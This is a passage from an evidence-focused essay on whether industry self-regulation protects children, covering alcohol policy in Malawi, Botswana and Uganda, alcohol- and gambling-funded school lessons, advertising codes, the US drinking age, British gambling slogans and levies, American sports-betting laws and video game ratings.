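Malawi rejected the industry's draft. *Alcohol policies in Malawi* (Matanje Mwagomba, Nkhata and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from interviews with 32 people and a review of 12 national documents. Several non-governmental organisations attended the industry's first meeting in 2006, saw that no ministry responsible for alcohol harm was there, and left. One of them, Drug Fight Malawi, started a separate process with money from FORUT, and in 2009 the government formed a task force that excluded the industry. FORUT also hired a consultant to help write the first draft of the new policy, so an outside group with its own aims helped write this policy too, although FORUT sold nothing the policy would restrict.

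At a national meeting in 2011, drinks companies complained that they had been left out and that the draft did not cover "responsible drinking". The task force revised the draft and met the companies again in 2013. Some interviewees said industry representatives also approached ministers directly to stress the taxes the companies paid. The cabinet adopted the policy in January 2017, eight years after the task force began work. It restricts the availability of alcohol and proposes taxing drinks by strength, but sets no schedule for tax increases and does not ban all advertising. Matanje Mwagomba and colleagues attribute the delay largely to industry interference and to the government's dependence on charities for funding.

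In Botswana, the industry's draft reappeared in 2008, when the new president, Ian Khama, proposed higher alcohol taxes. The government introduced a 30 percent levy later that year. *Harmful Use of Alcohol*, a review of alcohol policy in the region, describes the high-profile legal battles that followed. It also reports that after Bakke and Endal published their analysis, companies moved from drafting policies to quieter lobbying and sponsorship.

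Uganda approved a policy of its own in June 2019 that called for strong controls on marketing, price and availability. According to *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing*, a study of drinks companies' social media in Uganda, the government has done little to lead the policy's implementation. Industry groups opposed a 2022 bill that would limit advertising and opening hours and ban sales to under-18s.

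The industry drafts were defensive legislation if they were meant to displace other policies. The WHO's member states called for evidence-based strategies on alcohol in 2005, and the first industry workshops followed soon afterwards. Bakke and Endal infer that the companies wanted policies in place before any international recommendations arrived. The timing fits, but no internal papers confirm the motive, unlike in the tobacco case. The drafts gave children no measurable protection in any of the four countries. They may not have harmed children much either, since only Lesotho adopted one, and Uganda took just as long as Malawi to approve a policy.

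### School lessons that drinks companies fund

In 1991 American distillers founded the Century Council to campaign against underage drinking and drunk driving. Renamed the Foundation for Advancing Alcohol Responsibility in 2014, it offers free lessons for children aged 9 to 13, among other programmes, and points to the fall in underage drinking since 1991. The share of American students in their final year of school who had drunk alcohol in the past month did fall, from about 54 percent in 1991 to about 24 percent in 2023. But teenage drinking also fell in Britain, Scandinavia and Australia, where the foundation's lessons can't be the reason.

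Randomised trials have compared one of the council's programmes, a computer course for university students called Alcohol 101, with face-to-face counselling for students who had broken campus alcohol rules. Women who took the course reduced their drinking less than women who had counselling, while men did about equally well with either. Counselling costs far more, so this isn't a bad result for the course, but the students in these trials were already drinking.

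More detailed evidence about lessons for children comes from Britain. van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the curriculum*, analysed the materials of three programmes whose providers have received industry money, collecting them between 2017 and 2019:

| Programme | Industry funding | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed, a touring play with lessons | Diageo, the maker of Guinness and Smirnoff, since 2005 | Four lesson plans, 19 pages |
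| Talk About Alcohol | Corporate partners, 21 to 40 percent of the charity's income | A 116-page teachers' manual and a website |
| Drinkaware for Education | Drinks companies fund the charity | Five lesson plans, in primary and secondary versions |

Two researchers read everything separately, labelled recurring themes and agreed on a common set. They found that the lessons in all three programmes blamed underage drinking mainly on peer pressure and poor choices, and left out the price, availability and advertising of alcohol. A Smashed lesson on influences asked pupils to consider the weather, the news, friends and Facebook, but not the companies that advertise there.

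Some of the material made alcohol seem normal or attractive. In a version of musical chairs in Talk About Alcohol, younger children could name five brands. An exercise for 14- to 16-year-olds, "Balancing Act", set the harms of alcoholism and fights against the benefits to drinkers, bars, city centres and bottle manufacturers. The phrase "responsible drinking" appeared 28 times in the manual.

The Tobacco Institute's booklets had similar gaps. But the study of the British lessons has limits. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues chose two of the three programmes partly because earlier research had criticised them. They analysed no lessons from independent providers, which often discuss peer pressure at length too. They examined what the lessons contained and left the lessons' effect on pupils to later research.

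They could not find a formal evaluation of Drinkaware's lessons. Diageo's stated goal for Smashed was to reach more than five million people by 2025. Talk About Alcohol, however, has had a fairly good test. The National Foundation for Educational Research, an independent English institute, followed about 4,000 pupils from age 12 or 13, some in schools that used the lessons and others in similar schools that did not. At the final survey, 49 percent of pupils in the schools that used the lessons had already had an alcoholic drink, compared with 63 percent in the other schools. The evaluators found no clear difference in how often pupils drank or got drunk.

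A gap of 14 points is large for a few school lessons. The institute matched schools instead of assigning them at random, and the schools that volunteered may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took the subject. Even so, this is better evidence than the tobacco companies produced for their campaigns, and it shows that a programme with some industry money can do some good. Independent lessons have a mixed record too. A 2011 Cochrane review covering 53 trials of school prevention programmes found that six of the 11 trials of alcohol-specific lessons showed some benefit.

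Governments have had to decide whether the possible benefit of industry-funded lessons justifies the conflict of interest. Drinkaware has an Irish counterpart with similar funding, and the campaign group Alcohol Action Ireland objected to its access to schools. The Irish government has since told schools not to use material funded by the alcohol industry, and the health service produces its own. Refusing such material is harder in poorer countries, where a company's lessons may be the only ones available. *Pursuing profit at the expense of public health?* (Mitchell and Uny, 2025), a report commissioned by FORUT, collected 61 recent examples of drinks companies' activities in six African countries and found that the education programmes appeared to be aimed mostly at young people.

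### Who judges an advertisement

US law places few specific limits on alcohol advertising. Three trade associations, for beer, wine and spirits, have each written a code for their members. The codes restrict what advertisements contain, such as cartoon characters that appeal to children, and which audiences they may reach.

Anyone can complain about an advertisement, but the associations decide who judges the complaint. In the United States, a board of executives from member companies rules on complaints about spirits, and outside advisers step in mainly when the board is split. A complaint about beer goes first to the brewer, and a complainant unhappy with the reply can take it to a panel from outside the industry. In Britain, the Portman Group, which drinks producers fund, leaves decisions on packaging and promotion to a panel with independent members. It can ask shops to stop stocking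 a product, so its rulings have more force than an American board's rulings on a company outside its association.

Australia's voluntary code had a weaker design. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* describes a government agency's 2012 review, which criticized the code for covering what advertisements showed but not where they appeared, and for having no penalties. A separate exemption let alcohol advertisements run during live sport on television at hours when they would otherwise be banned. The code's managers added placement rules in 2017. Similar gaps are common. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a review of policies in rich countries, covered 27 studies of self-regulation, mostly of food and alcohol marketing. Only seven cases had any enforcement on paper, and in practice it was absent or very light.

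Whether an advertisement is found to break an industry code can depend on who judges it. Thomas Babor and colleagues asked 15 public health professionals to rate beer advertisements from a decade of American college basketball tournaments against the brewers' own code. Between 35 and 74 percent of the advertisements broke it, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. In a small sample of Facebook advertisements, 82 percent broke at least one guideline, according to *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*. Health professionals may be stricter than the average viewer, but the wide range in the basketball study also shows that the rules are vague, which favours whoever interprets them.

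In 2017 Jonathan Noel, Babor and Katherine Robaina published a systematic review of 96 publications on alcohol marketing. All 19 studies that tested advertisements against a specific code, and all 25 that analysed content in other ways, found material that could harm children and adolescents. The 57 studies that measured exposure found it high on television, radio, outdoor posters and other media. The review found that young people's exposure had increased even as companies complied better with their own placement rules.

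### The placement rule and the FTC's view

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has viewed the industry's codes more favourably. Since the 1990s it has ordered the major alcohol companies to hand over data on their advertising and has published reports on it. In 1999 the codes allowed an advertisement wherever at least half the audience was 21 or over, and only half the companies could show that nearly all their advertisements complied. The FTC asked for a stricter limit, and in 2003 the industry raised the required adult share to 70 percent. In 2014 the FTC reported that about 93 percent of placements met that standard.

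These reports are the best evidence that self-regulation can improve when a government agency can demand data and has the power to do worse. The companies tightened their rule, and most followed it. However, the rule itself does little to limit how many children see an advertisement. In 2011 the industry set the required share at 71.6 percent, which was the share of Americans aged 21 or over. An advertisement is therefore acceptable wherever the audience is no younger than the country as a whole. The figures in this example are invented:

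| | Popular sports broadcast | Small music show |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 20 million | 100,000 |
| Share under 21 | 25% | 40% |
| Viewers under 21 | 5 million | 40,000 |
| Advertisement allowed | Yes | No |

Young people can see more alcohol advertising even as compliance with the code improves. A brewer that moved its advertisements from the music show to the sports broadcast would comply better and reach 125 times as many young people. The Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, an American research group, estimated that the average young person saw 71 percent more alcohol advertisements on television in 2009 than in 2001, mainly because distillers started advertising on cable channels.

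A company that misses its target in 7 percent of cases overall may miss it much more often where children are watching. When the CDC examined advertisements on the programmes most popular with young people in 25 television markets in 2010, nearly a quarter broke the industry's limit.

The codes' effect on drinking is less clear. Studies that follow teenagers over time find that those who see more alcohol marketing are more likely to start drinking or to drink heavily later, though teenagers already curious about alcohol may also notice more advertisements. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, which assessed existing reviews, found no usable evidence either way on whether self-regulation changes how much people drink. Researchers have shown, however, that the codes fail at their stated purpose of keeping alcohol advertising away from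 children. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?* found that companies still cite the codes as a reason not to pass laws.

### The drinking age of 21

Congress set a national drinking age against the industry's wishes. Most American states had a drinking age of 21 after Prohibition, but 29 lowered theirs between 1970 and 1975, when the voting age fell to 18. Road deaths among young drivers rose in many of those states, and some raised the age again. In 1980 Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. Her group, federal safety officials and Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey pressed for a national limit because teenagers were crossing state lines to drink and then driving home.

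Brewers, bar owners and restaurants opposed the bill. They preferred education and tougher action against drunk drivers of all ages, a position close to that of the African drafts two decades later. President Reagan also opposed it at first, as an intrusion on the states, but signed it in July 1984. The law withheld 5 percent of federal highway money in the first year, and 10 percent a year after that, from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. By mid-1988 every state had complied. The law had no clause comparable to the preemption that the tobacco industry won, and states remained free to be stricter.

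The usual estimate of the benefit is large. A 2001 systematic review for the CDC's prevention task force found that crashes among the affected age groups typically fell by about 16 percent when states raised the drinking age and rose by about 10 percent when states lowered it. The federal road safety agency assumes that the law cuts deaths in crashes involving drivers aged 18 to 20 by 13 percent. Applying that rate to the deaths that occurred, it estimated that the law saved almost 32,000 lives between 1975 and 2017.

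That total depends heavily on the 13 percent. If the true figure were 5 percent, the same calculation would give about 11,000. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum argued in 2009 that the drinking age has a much smaller effect than officials assume. Using three decades of state data, they found that any national reduction in deaths came from states that had raised the age on their own, before Congress acted. Even in those states, the reduction faded soon after the first year. States that acted under federal pressure saw little change. Safer cars, seat belt laws and harsher penalties for drunk driving arrived at the same time, and road deaths also fell in Canada, where the drinking age stayed at 18 or 19.

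Another study avoids many of these problems by comparing Americans just before and just after their 21st birthdays. Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin, also in 2009, found that the number of days on which people drank rose by 21 percent at that point and their death rate by 9 percent, mainly because of road accidents, alcohol-related deaths and suicide. Cars and seat belt laws do not change on a person's birthday, so the drinking age must be reducing deaths among people under 21. The comparison can't show how many of those deaths the law prevents and how many it only postpones until people can drink legally.

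The two findings may be compatible. A state that raised its drinking age because voters demanded it probably enforced the limit better than one that did so to keep its highway money. Tobacco sales bans likewise worked only where officials inspected shops. The law has almost certainly saved lives, probably several thousand at least, though fewer than the official total if Miron and Tetelbaum are even partly right. No one has shown that the African drafts, the school lessons or the advertising codes saved lives.

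South Africa's draft Liquor Amendment Bill of 2016 included a higher drinking age, limits on advertising, and liability for manufacturers and retailers that broke the rules. Mitchell and Uny summarise a study that used freedom of information requests and found 14 industry organisations active on the bill between 2016 and 2022. The industry pressed for self-regulation instead and paid for economic assessments that slowed the bill. By 2025 the bill had still not become law.

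## Gambling: safer-gambling slogans, school programmes and sports-betting laws

British bookmakers adopted the drinks industry's methods, with a slogan, school lessons and a voluntary limit on advertising. Britain is a useful case because researchers tested the slogan in experiments and the government has since taken over some of the work that companies used to fund on their own terms. Most gambling companies could not advertise on television until September 2007, when the Gambling Act 2005 allowed it. They then advertised heavily.

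### "When the Fun Stops, Stop"

In 2014 William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power, then four of Britain's largest gambling companies, formed the Senet Group in response to public concern about their advertising. It described itself as independent, although two of its five board members came from the industry. Its main work was a campaign built on the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop". *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the slogan's history from campaign materials and interviews. The advertising agency that devised the slogan also worked for gambling companies. In the first version the word "FUN" was larger than the rest, and the group made it smaller in June 2015. By 2018 the slogan appeared on about 40 percent of gambling advertisements. It was also on the sleeves of professional footballers' shirts, where children could see it.

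The campaign's message was that most people gamble happily and a vulnerable few lose control. The group's chair told BBC radio of looking for something the industry did to cause severe losses and finding nothing. To show that the campaign worked, the group paid a market research company to survey about 2,000 adults twice a year from 2015 to 2017. The company asked them whether they recognised the slogan and whether it had prompted them to gamble more responsibly, but did not measure their gambling. In 2018 the Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces Britain's advertising codes, rejected the group's claim that the campaign reduced harm.

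Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) measured betting directly in *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message*. They recruited British adults who already gambled, gave them money, and showed the slogan to a randomly chosen group. Participants kept whatever they did not bet, plus any winnings.

| Task | Participants | Bets with and without the slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse small bets on a football match | 506 | 41.3% of bets accepted with it, 37.8% without |
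| Online roulette | 1,500 | Those who saw the yellow version bet 3.64% more of their available money; a black-and-white version made no credible difference |
| Bets on real football matches | 1,003 | No credible difference |

The gap in the first experiment could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.22, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.61). *No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2020) lists the industry's other objections: the slogan lacked the usual "18+" and charity logos, the bets were only 10 pence each, and people were not gambling their own money. For the later experiments, the researchers copied the current version of the slogan from the industry's website and raised the sum to £3, which participants had earned in an earlier task. That only partly answers the third objection, since £3 earned in a survey is still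 easier to lose than wages.

The experiments are good evidence that the slogan does not make people bet less while they are looking at it. The most favourable end of the first experiment's interval is a fall of only 7 percent in the odds of accepting a bet. The evidence that the slogan makes people bet more is weak, because only one comparison showed an increase and its interval started at zero. The experiments included no children and could not test whether seeing the slogan for years persuades some people to seek help.

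In 2020 the Senet Group dissolved and passed the campaign to the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's main trade body. Companies then changed the slogan to "Take time to think". Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested the new slogan too, on 2,305 people playing online roulette (*Evaluation of the 'take time to think' safer gambling message*, 2023). One group saw it throughout the game, and another also got a pop-up just before starting. Neither group's behaviour differed credibly from that of people who saw no message.

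More recent studies have looked for better wording. In a study for GambleAware, a charity that gambling companies funded, 46 percent of gamblers found "Gambling can be addictive" the stronger message, against 35 percent for "Take time to think" (SBC News, 2024). Like the Senet Group's surveys, the study measured what people find striking. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a research organisation, tested redesigned messages in a trial and recommended more research on whether they change behaviour. The government has announced that independently designed messages will replace the industry's from 2026, more than a decade after the first slogan appeared, but nobody yet knows whether they will work better.

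### The ban on television advertisements during matches

In September 2018 the opposition Labour Party promised to ban betting advertisements during live sport. That December the betting companies announced a voluntary ban, which became known as the "whistle-to-whistle" ban and took effect on 1 August 2019. It covered live televised sport before 9 p.m., except horse and greyhound racing, from five minutes before the start to five minutes after the end.

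A newspaper audit had already found that more than half of the gambling advertisements shown during matches over Christmas 2018 fell outside the period that the ban would cover. The audit, reported by Sports Business Daily (2019), counted more than 250 advertisements, about 16 per match.

Within that period the ban seems to have worked. The research firm Enders Analysis found that exposure to betting advertisements during live sport before 9 p.m. fell by 78 percent, according to PoliticsHome's *Children unable to see TV betting ads before 9pm watershed*. It estimated that people saw 1.7 billion fewer advertisements in the first five months, and it found no apparent shift to other evening sports programmes. The Betting and Gaming Council often cites a 97 percent fall in the number children saw, but that figure covers only the times when the ban applied. McGrane, Pryce and Field (2025), in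 *The association between the 'whistle-to-whistle' ban and the presence of gambling advertising*, looked beyond football and found that advertising increased around live horse racing.

The larger gap was promotion outside commercials. Viewers still saw betting logos on shirts and pitchside boards, and companies kept advertising on social media. In a later study of Premier League football, the University of Bristol's *Government urged to protect football fans in the wake of continued failures* reports more than 13,000 gambling messages during match play. Clubs had by then agreed to remove betting sponsors from shirt fronts from 2026, but only 9.6 percent of the messages in live broadcasts appeared there. A message can be a logo in view for a moment, so 13,000 messages are not equivalent to 13,000 commercials.

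The ban seems to have played a modest part in reducing the number of gambling advertisements children see on television. The Advertising Standards Authority estimated that children saw an average of 4.4 a week in 2013, 3.2 in 2018 and 2.5 in 2019. Most of the fall came before the ban, and children were also watching less television. Meanwhile, gambling companies moved online. In the Gambling Commission's 2026 school survey, 55 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds said they saw or heard gambling advertising at least once a week on social media, and 52 percent said they did on television.

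Stopping commercials during matches probably cost the leading bookmakers little. Like Philip Morris, they had well-known brands, and each could save money on advertising if its rivals stopped too. The voluntary ban may also have made a law seem less urgent. The government's 2023 plans for gambling reform left advertising in sport to the sports bodies and the industry, though ministers also had to consider how much sport earns from betting.

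Parliament has since become less patient. In a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), an MP presenting a cross-party group's report called the industry's advertising ban an example of voluntary measures that had not worked. In September 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, with some exemptions, and judged the partly self-regulated system insufficient. The industry had told an earlier Lords inquiry that there was no real evidence linking advertising to problem gambling. The link is hard to prove because companies advertise most where people already like to bet, a difficulty the committee discussed in its report. But the industry's argument is odd, because it presents its own advertising ban as a way to protect children.

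### School lessons that gambling companies fund

Bookmakers have funded two British charities, YGAM and GamCare, to teach young people about gambling. YGAM's founders included people whose families had been harmed by gambling. In 2020, members of the Betting and Gaming Council committed £10 million to a joint programme run by the charities. This alliance of sincere campaigners and a commercial sponsor resembles those Bruce Yandle described.

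van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Agnogenic practices*, studied three British youth programmes funded by the industry. "Agnogenic" means producing ignorance or doubt. Using a published list of ways in which companies have done this, they examined how the teaching materials used evidence, and then checked the programmes' evaluations and claims of effectiveness. They found several of these practices in the materials. In a related article the same year, van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and Petticrew argued that the lessons made children and families responsible for avoiding harm and presented gambling as a normal activity to be managed well. That is close to what Petticrew and van Schalkwyk had found in alcohol lessons.

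YGAM responds to such criticism by saying that it is an independent charity and that donors do not influence what it teaches. Outside education bodies have also approved its training. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that bookmakers write the lessons, but a less complete answer to the argument about what the lessons leave out, because a charity can avoid a subject without a donor telling it to. However, independent lessons may also focus on individual choices, since pupils can change those but not the law on advertising.

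Neither side has strong evidence on whether the lessons reduce gambling. Researchers have run a small randomised trial of an independent programme, PRoGRAM-A, which spreads messages through pupils' friendships. *Protocol for a pilot cluster randomised controlled trial of PRoGRAM-A* explains that the trial was meant to find out whether schools and pupils would accept the programme and whether a full trial was worth running. It also notes that the gambling industry funds a large proportion of research on programmes like these.

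### From donations to a compulsory levy

The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers impose a levy on gambling companies, but they did not do so for almost two decades. Companies' licences required them to donate to research, prevention and treatment but let them choose how much, and some gave token sums. GambleAware distributed most of the money. In 2019 the largest firms promised to raise their donations to 1 percent of revenue.

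A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of revenue after winnings, depending on the type of gambling, and online companies pay the highest rate. Because the levy is a percentage, it burdens a small firm no more than a large one in the same line of business. Public bodies now decide how to spend it:

| Use | Share | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
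| Treatment | 50% | NHS England and its counterparts in Scotland and Wales |
| Prevention | 30% | The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Research | 20% | UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder |

*UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre* (Focus Gaming News) reports a research share of £22.1 million for 2025–26, which implies a total of about £110 million. The UK government describes its prevention plans as "fully independent of the influence of the gambling industry".

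The levy has changed who chooses the work more than who does it. YGAM and GamCare are among the organisations sharing £25.4 million in the first round of prevention grants, according to SBC News (2026). Pupils may therefore hear much the same lessons as before, but a bookmaker that dislikes a lesson can no longer cut its donation to the charity. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reports calls by some academics to bar researchers who had taken GambleAware's money from levy funding for at least three years. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist who had called for a levy in 2014, said a five-year wait was good practice.

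Starting again risks losing expertise, since most people with experience in the field had worked under the old system. GambleAware closed in March 2026, and the founder of another gambling charity told SBC News that this and other closures to come could drive experienced people out of the sector. The companies' money paid for treatment and advice that the state was not providing. But their donations also helped successive governments to leave the levy unused, and during those years organisations that relied on the industry's goodwill chose much of the research on its products.

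### How many children gamble

The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, surveys pupils every year. In 2026, 3,867 pupils aged 11 to 17 filled in its online form in class. The survey counts a score of four or more on a set of questions adapted for young people as problem gambling.

| Share of 11- to 17-year-olds | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled with their own money in the past year | 26% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
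| Had a problem-gambling score | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

These figures show no clear trend. The problem-gambling figure for 2026 represents about 35 pupils, so a few schools could move it noticeably. BBC News' *Rise in teenage problem gamblers, says survey* correctly reported in 2024 that the survey's rate had more than doubled, but the rate has fallen in both years since. The Commission considers it relatively stable. In 2022, 31 percent of pupils surveyed had gambled with their own money, but that survey left out independent schools and 16- to 17-year-olds in Year 12, so the comparison is rough.

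The survey's figures also depend on how gambling is defined. Most of the spending was on arcade machines such as penny pushers and claw grabs, which 19 percent of pupils had used and which children may legally play. Another 11 percent had bet with friends or family. *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money, UKGC Survey Finds* (Mullan, 2026) reports that only 5 percent had spent money on gambling that the law restricts by age. Industry analysts dispute the survey for other reasons, and one of the disputed figures, according to *Fact or fantasy?* (Bjoerck, 2026), is the Commission's finding that 74 percent of pupils had never gambled. That figure appears to mean that they had not gambled with their own money, since 55 percent had some experience of gambling.

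Public Health Wales' *More than one in five year 11 boys in Wales report gambling* (2026) found a significant rise in gambling among boys aged 15 and 16. The share who had gambled with their own money in the previous week rose from 18.2 percent in 2023 to 21.4 percent in 2025, according to Nation.Cymru's *More than one in five Year 11 boys in Wales report gambling* (2026). This does not necessarily conflict with the British survey, because the British figure also rose between those years and the Welsh survey does not yet include 2026.

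Neither survey can show whether the industry's measures protected anyone. The slogan, the television ban and the levy applied across the country, so there is no comparable group of British children without them, and arcade machines, which account for much of the total, have little to do with bookmakers' advertising. The survey is more useful for finding gaps in protection. Among pupils who had used betting or casino sites or similar online gambling, 29 percent had used a parent's account with permission and 8 percent without it. An age check at registration cannot stop either group. Of all pupils, 22 percent had paid to open loot boxes, which give random prizes in video games and which British law does not generally treat as gambling.

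### How American operators shaped betting laws

In the United States, gambling companies bargained over the law itself. In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting, and nearly 40 states have since legalised it. Each of those states had to decide who could take bets, how much to tax them and how old customers must be, and the companies that wanted licences had strong views on all three.

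DraftKings and FanDuel already had experience backing laws on their own business. They began with daily fantasy sports, in which customers pay to pick a team of real players and win money if those players do well, and in 2016 they supported state laws that made these contests clearly legal. Virginia's law, the first, set a $50,000 registration fee, which the two market leaders could easily afford but most small fantasy sites could not.

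After 2018, the National Basketball Association and Major League Baseball also circulated a model bill that would have paid leagues 1 percent of everything bet and made bookmakers buy official data for some bets. No state granted the payment, but several adopted the data requirement.

In a November 2022 investigation of the operators' lobbying, The New York Times reported that lobbyists in Kansas entertained legislators with drinks and cigars while the betting bill was before them. The resulting law taxed betting revenue at only 10 percent and let companies deduct the free bets they gave to attract customers. The Times also reported that the industry's forecasts of tax revenue were often too optimistic. The hospitality and the favourable terms suggest influence, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the hospitality led to the terms. Legislators had other reasons to keep taxes low,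 such as drawing customers from illegal bookmakers and from neighbouring Missouri, where sports betting was not yet legal.

### Illinois, and who gained from its licence limits

Illinois is a clearer example because two groups of companies fought in public over who could enter the market. Rush Street Gaming, which ran the state's most profitable casino, wanted to keep DraftKings and FanDuel out at first. It argued that they had offered fantasy contests in Illinois illegally, which was also the opinion of the state's attorney general in 2015. Legislators considered a three-year delay before settling on about 18 months. DraftKings and FanDuel paid for television advertisements attacking the proposal. The law passed in June 2019 with these terms:

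| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Casinos | A licence for betting in person and online, for up to $10 million |
| Online-only companies | Three licences at $20 million each, available 540 days after the first casino licence |
| Tax | 15 percent of revenue after winnings |
| Opening an account | In person, until the first online-only licence |
| Minimum age | 21 |
| College sport | No bets on Illinois college teams |

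The age limit cost the companies little, because Illinois casinos already admitted only people aged 21 or over and younger customers have less money to bet. The rule that did most to keep children out was probably the requirement to open accounts in person, because a clerk could compare the customer's face with an identity card. Its main commercial effect, though, was to bring online customers into casinos and racetracks. The governor suspended the rule for long periods during the pandemic, and it ended permanently in March 2022. Child protection had little to do with why it was adopted or ended, and its effect on under-21s is unknown.

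The delay held back DraftKings and FanDuel only briefly. Each partnered with a business that qualified for a licence, one with a casino and the other with a racetrack, and both were taking online bets by the end of August 2020, about two months after Rush Street. A smaller company that could not afford such a deal would have had to wait, and then pay $20 million before taking its first bet.

DraftKings and FanDuel now take more than two-thirds of American online betting revenue, probably more because of their customer lists from fantasy sports and their enormous spending on advertising than because of licence limits. The same two companies lead in Tennessee, which has no casinos to protect and sets no limit on the number of online licences, although each costs $750,000 a year. In Illinois the limits mostly favoured casinos over technology companies, and then favoured any company that could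 afford to rent a casino's licence.

Illinois was also free to raise its tax, and in 2024 it replaced the 15 percent rate with rates that rise from 20 to 40 percent as a company's revenue grows. The next year it added a charge of 25 cents on each of the first 20 million online bets a company takes in a year and 50 cents on each one after that. Both changes fall hardest on the largest companies, which objected and passed the new charge on to customers. An industry that helps write a tax law usually has to defend it every year, whereas the tobacco companies' preemption clauses were much harder to remove.

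It is hard to say whether state betting laws have protected young people. In a 2023 survey for the National Collegiate Athletic Association, 58 percent of Americans aged 18 to 22 had bet on sports at least once. The figure includes casual bets between friends, and a few states allow betting at 18, so it does not measure how well licensed companies check ages. Newer companies have also avoided the state limits. In January 2025 Kalshi, a federally supervised exchange, began selling contracts that pay out based on the results of sports events. It offered them nationwide to customers aged 18 and over, including in states where the minimum betting age is 21. By the end of that year DraftKings and FanDuel had launched similar products.

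## Video games: age ratings that shops enforced and loot box rules that companies ignored

American video game ratings are the best counterexample to the tobacco, alcohol and gambling cases, which give little reason to expect an industry's own rules to protect children. The industry created the ratings in 1994, and by 2011 shops were turning away most of the children who tried to buy games rated 17 and over. Game companies later helped write British rules for loot boxes (paid random rewards inside games), but hardly any of the leading mobile games followed them.

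### A rating board created under threat

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games such as Mortal Kombat, in which a player could tear out an opponent's spine. They then introduced a bill to create a federal commission that could impose ratings if the industry did not produce an adequate system within a year. The leading publishers formed a trade association, which founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994, and the bill went no further.

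To get a rating, a publisher answers a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, drugs and gambling in the game, and sends the board a video that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating, such as M ("Mature") for ages 17 and over. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and submit it again. Board staff may later play the finished game to check that the publisher left nothing out.

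Publishers pay for the rating, with a fee based on the game's budget, so the board depends on money from companies that usually want a lower age rating. But it has no American competitor for console games, so a publisher cannot look for a more lenient board. It can also punish companies that hide content. In 2005, after players unlocked a hidden sex scene in Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, the board raised the game's rating to "Adults Only", and several large chains stopped selling that version.

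No federal law requires video games to have a rating. But Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo insist on one for games on their consoles, and most large shops refused to stock unrated games, so publishers had little choice.

### How shops came to check ages

For several years the ratings did little to stop children from buying games. In June 1999, after the shootings at Columbine High School, President Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). For the study, the FTC sent 13- to 16-year-olds into shops and cinemas without a parent, much as inspectors sent minors to buy cigarettes. The table gives the percentage who managed to buy.

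| Survey | M-rated games | Tickets to R-rated films | Music CDs with a parental warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | 85 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 83 |
| 2005 | 42 | 39 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 56 |
| 2011 | 13 | 33 | 64 |
| 2013 | 13 | 24 | 47 |

*FTC Survey*, by the retailers' trade body, the Entertainment Merchants Association, describes the first results as an unpleasant surprise. Chains then trained their staff and programmed tills to prompt for identification when a clerk scanned an M-rated game. The FTC found that the share of game shops giving customers information about ratings or their enforcement rose from 12 percent in 2000 to 44 percent in 2005. National chains improved first. In 2005 they sold M-rated games to 35 percent of the young shoppers, compared with 63 percent at regional and local shops.

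In 2008 GameStop, the largest specialist games retailer, refused to sell to 94 percent of the young shoppers, while Wal-Mart and Best Buy refused 80 percent, according to the FTC (2008). Kotaku, a games news site, reported that Hollywood Video came last with 60 percent. The rating board hired the same surveyors for its own checks, and in November 2007 found that shops followed their policies 76 percent of the time. That was close to the FTC's overall figure a few months later, so the board does not seem to have inflated its members' results.

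These surveys have no control group, but films and music offer a rough comparison, since both industries faced the same surveys and the same public anger after Columbine. Sales to minors fell much faster for M-rated games than for R-rated film tickets or CDs with warning labels. Part of the gap with music arose because CD warnings set no minimum age for clerks to enforce. Game shops also faced a more specific threat. California, Illinois and several other states passed laws against selling violent games to minors, and in 2008 two members of Congress proposed fines of $5,000 for shops that ignored the ratings.

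Courts blocked the state laws because games are a form of speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's law by seven votes to two, and the majority cited the FTC's surveys as evidence that the voluntary system worked. The ratings helped protect the industry from a stricter rule, though the Court would probably have reached the same result without them. The FTC's 2013 survey again found that only 13 percent of young shoppers could buy an M-rated game, so shops did not relax enforcement after the ruling, at least at first.

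### What the shopper surveys leave out

The FTC's young shoppers visited physical shops, and the most recent survey is from 2013. Most American game sales have since moved to downloads, where no clerk sees the customer and a child can type in a false birthday. Parents can block games by rating on consoles, but only if they set up the controls. The refusal rates therefore describe a way of buying games that matters much less now.

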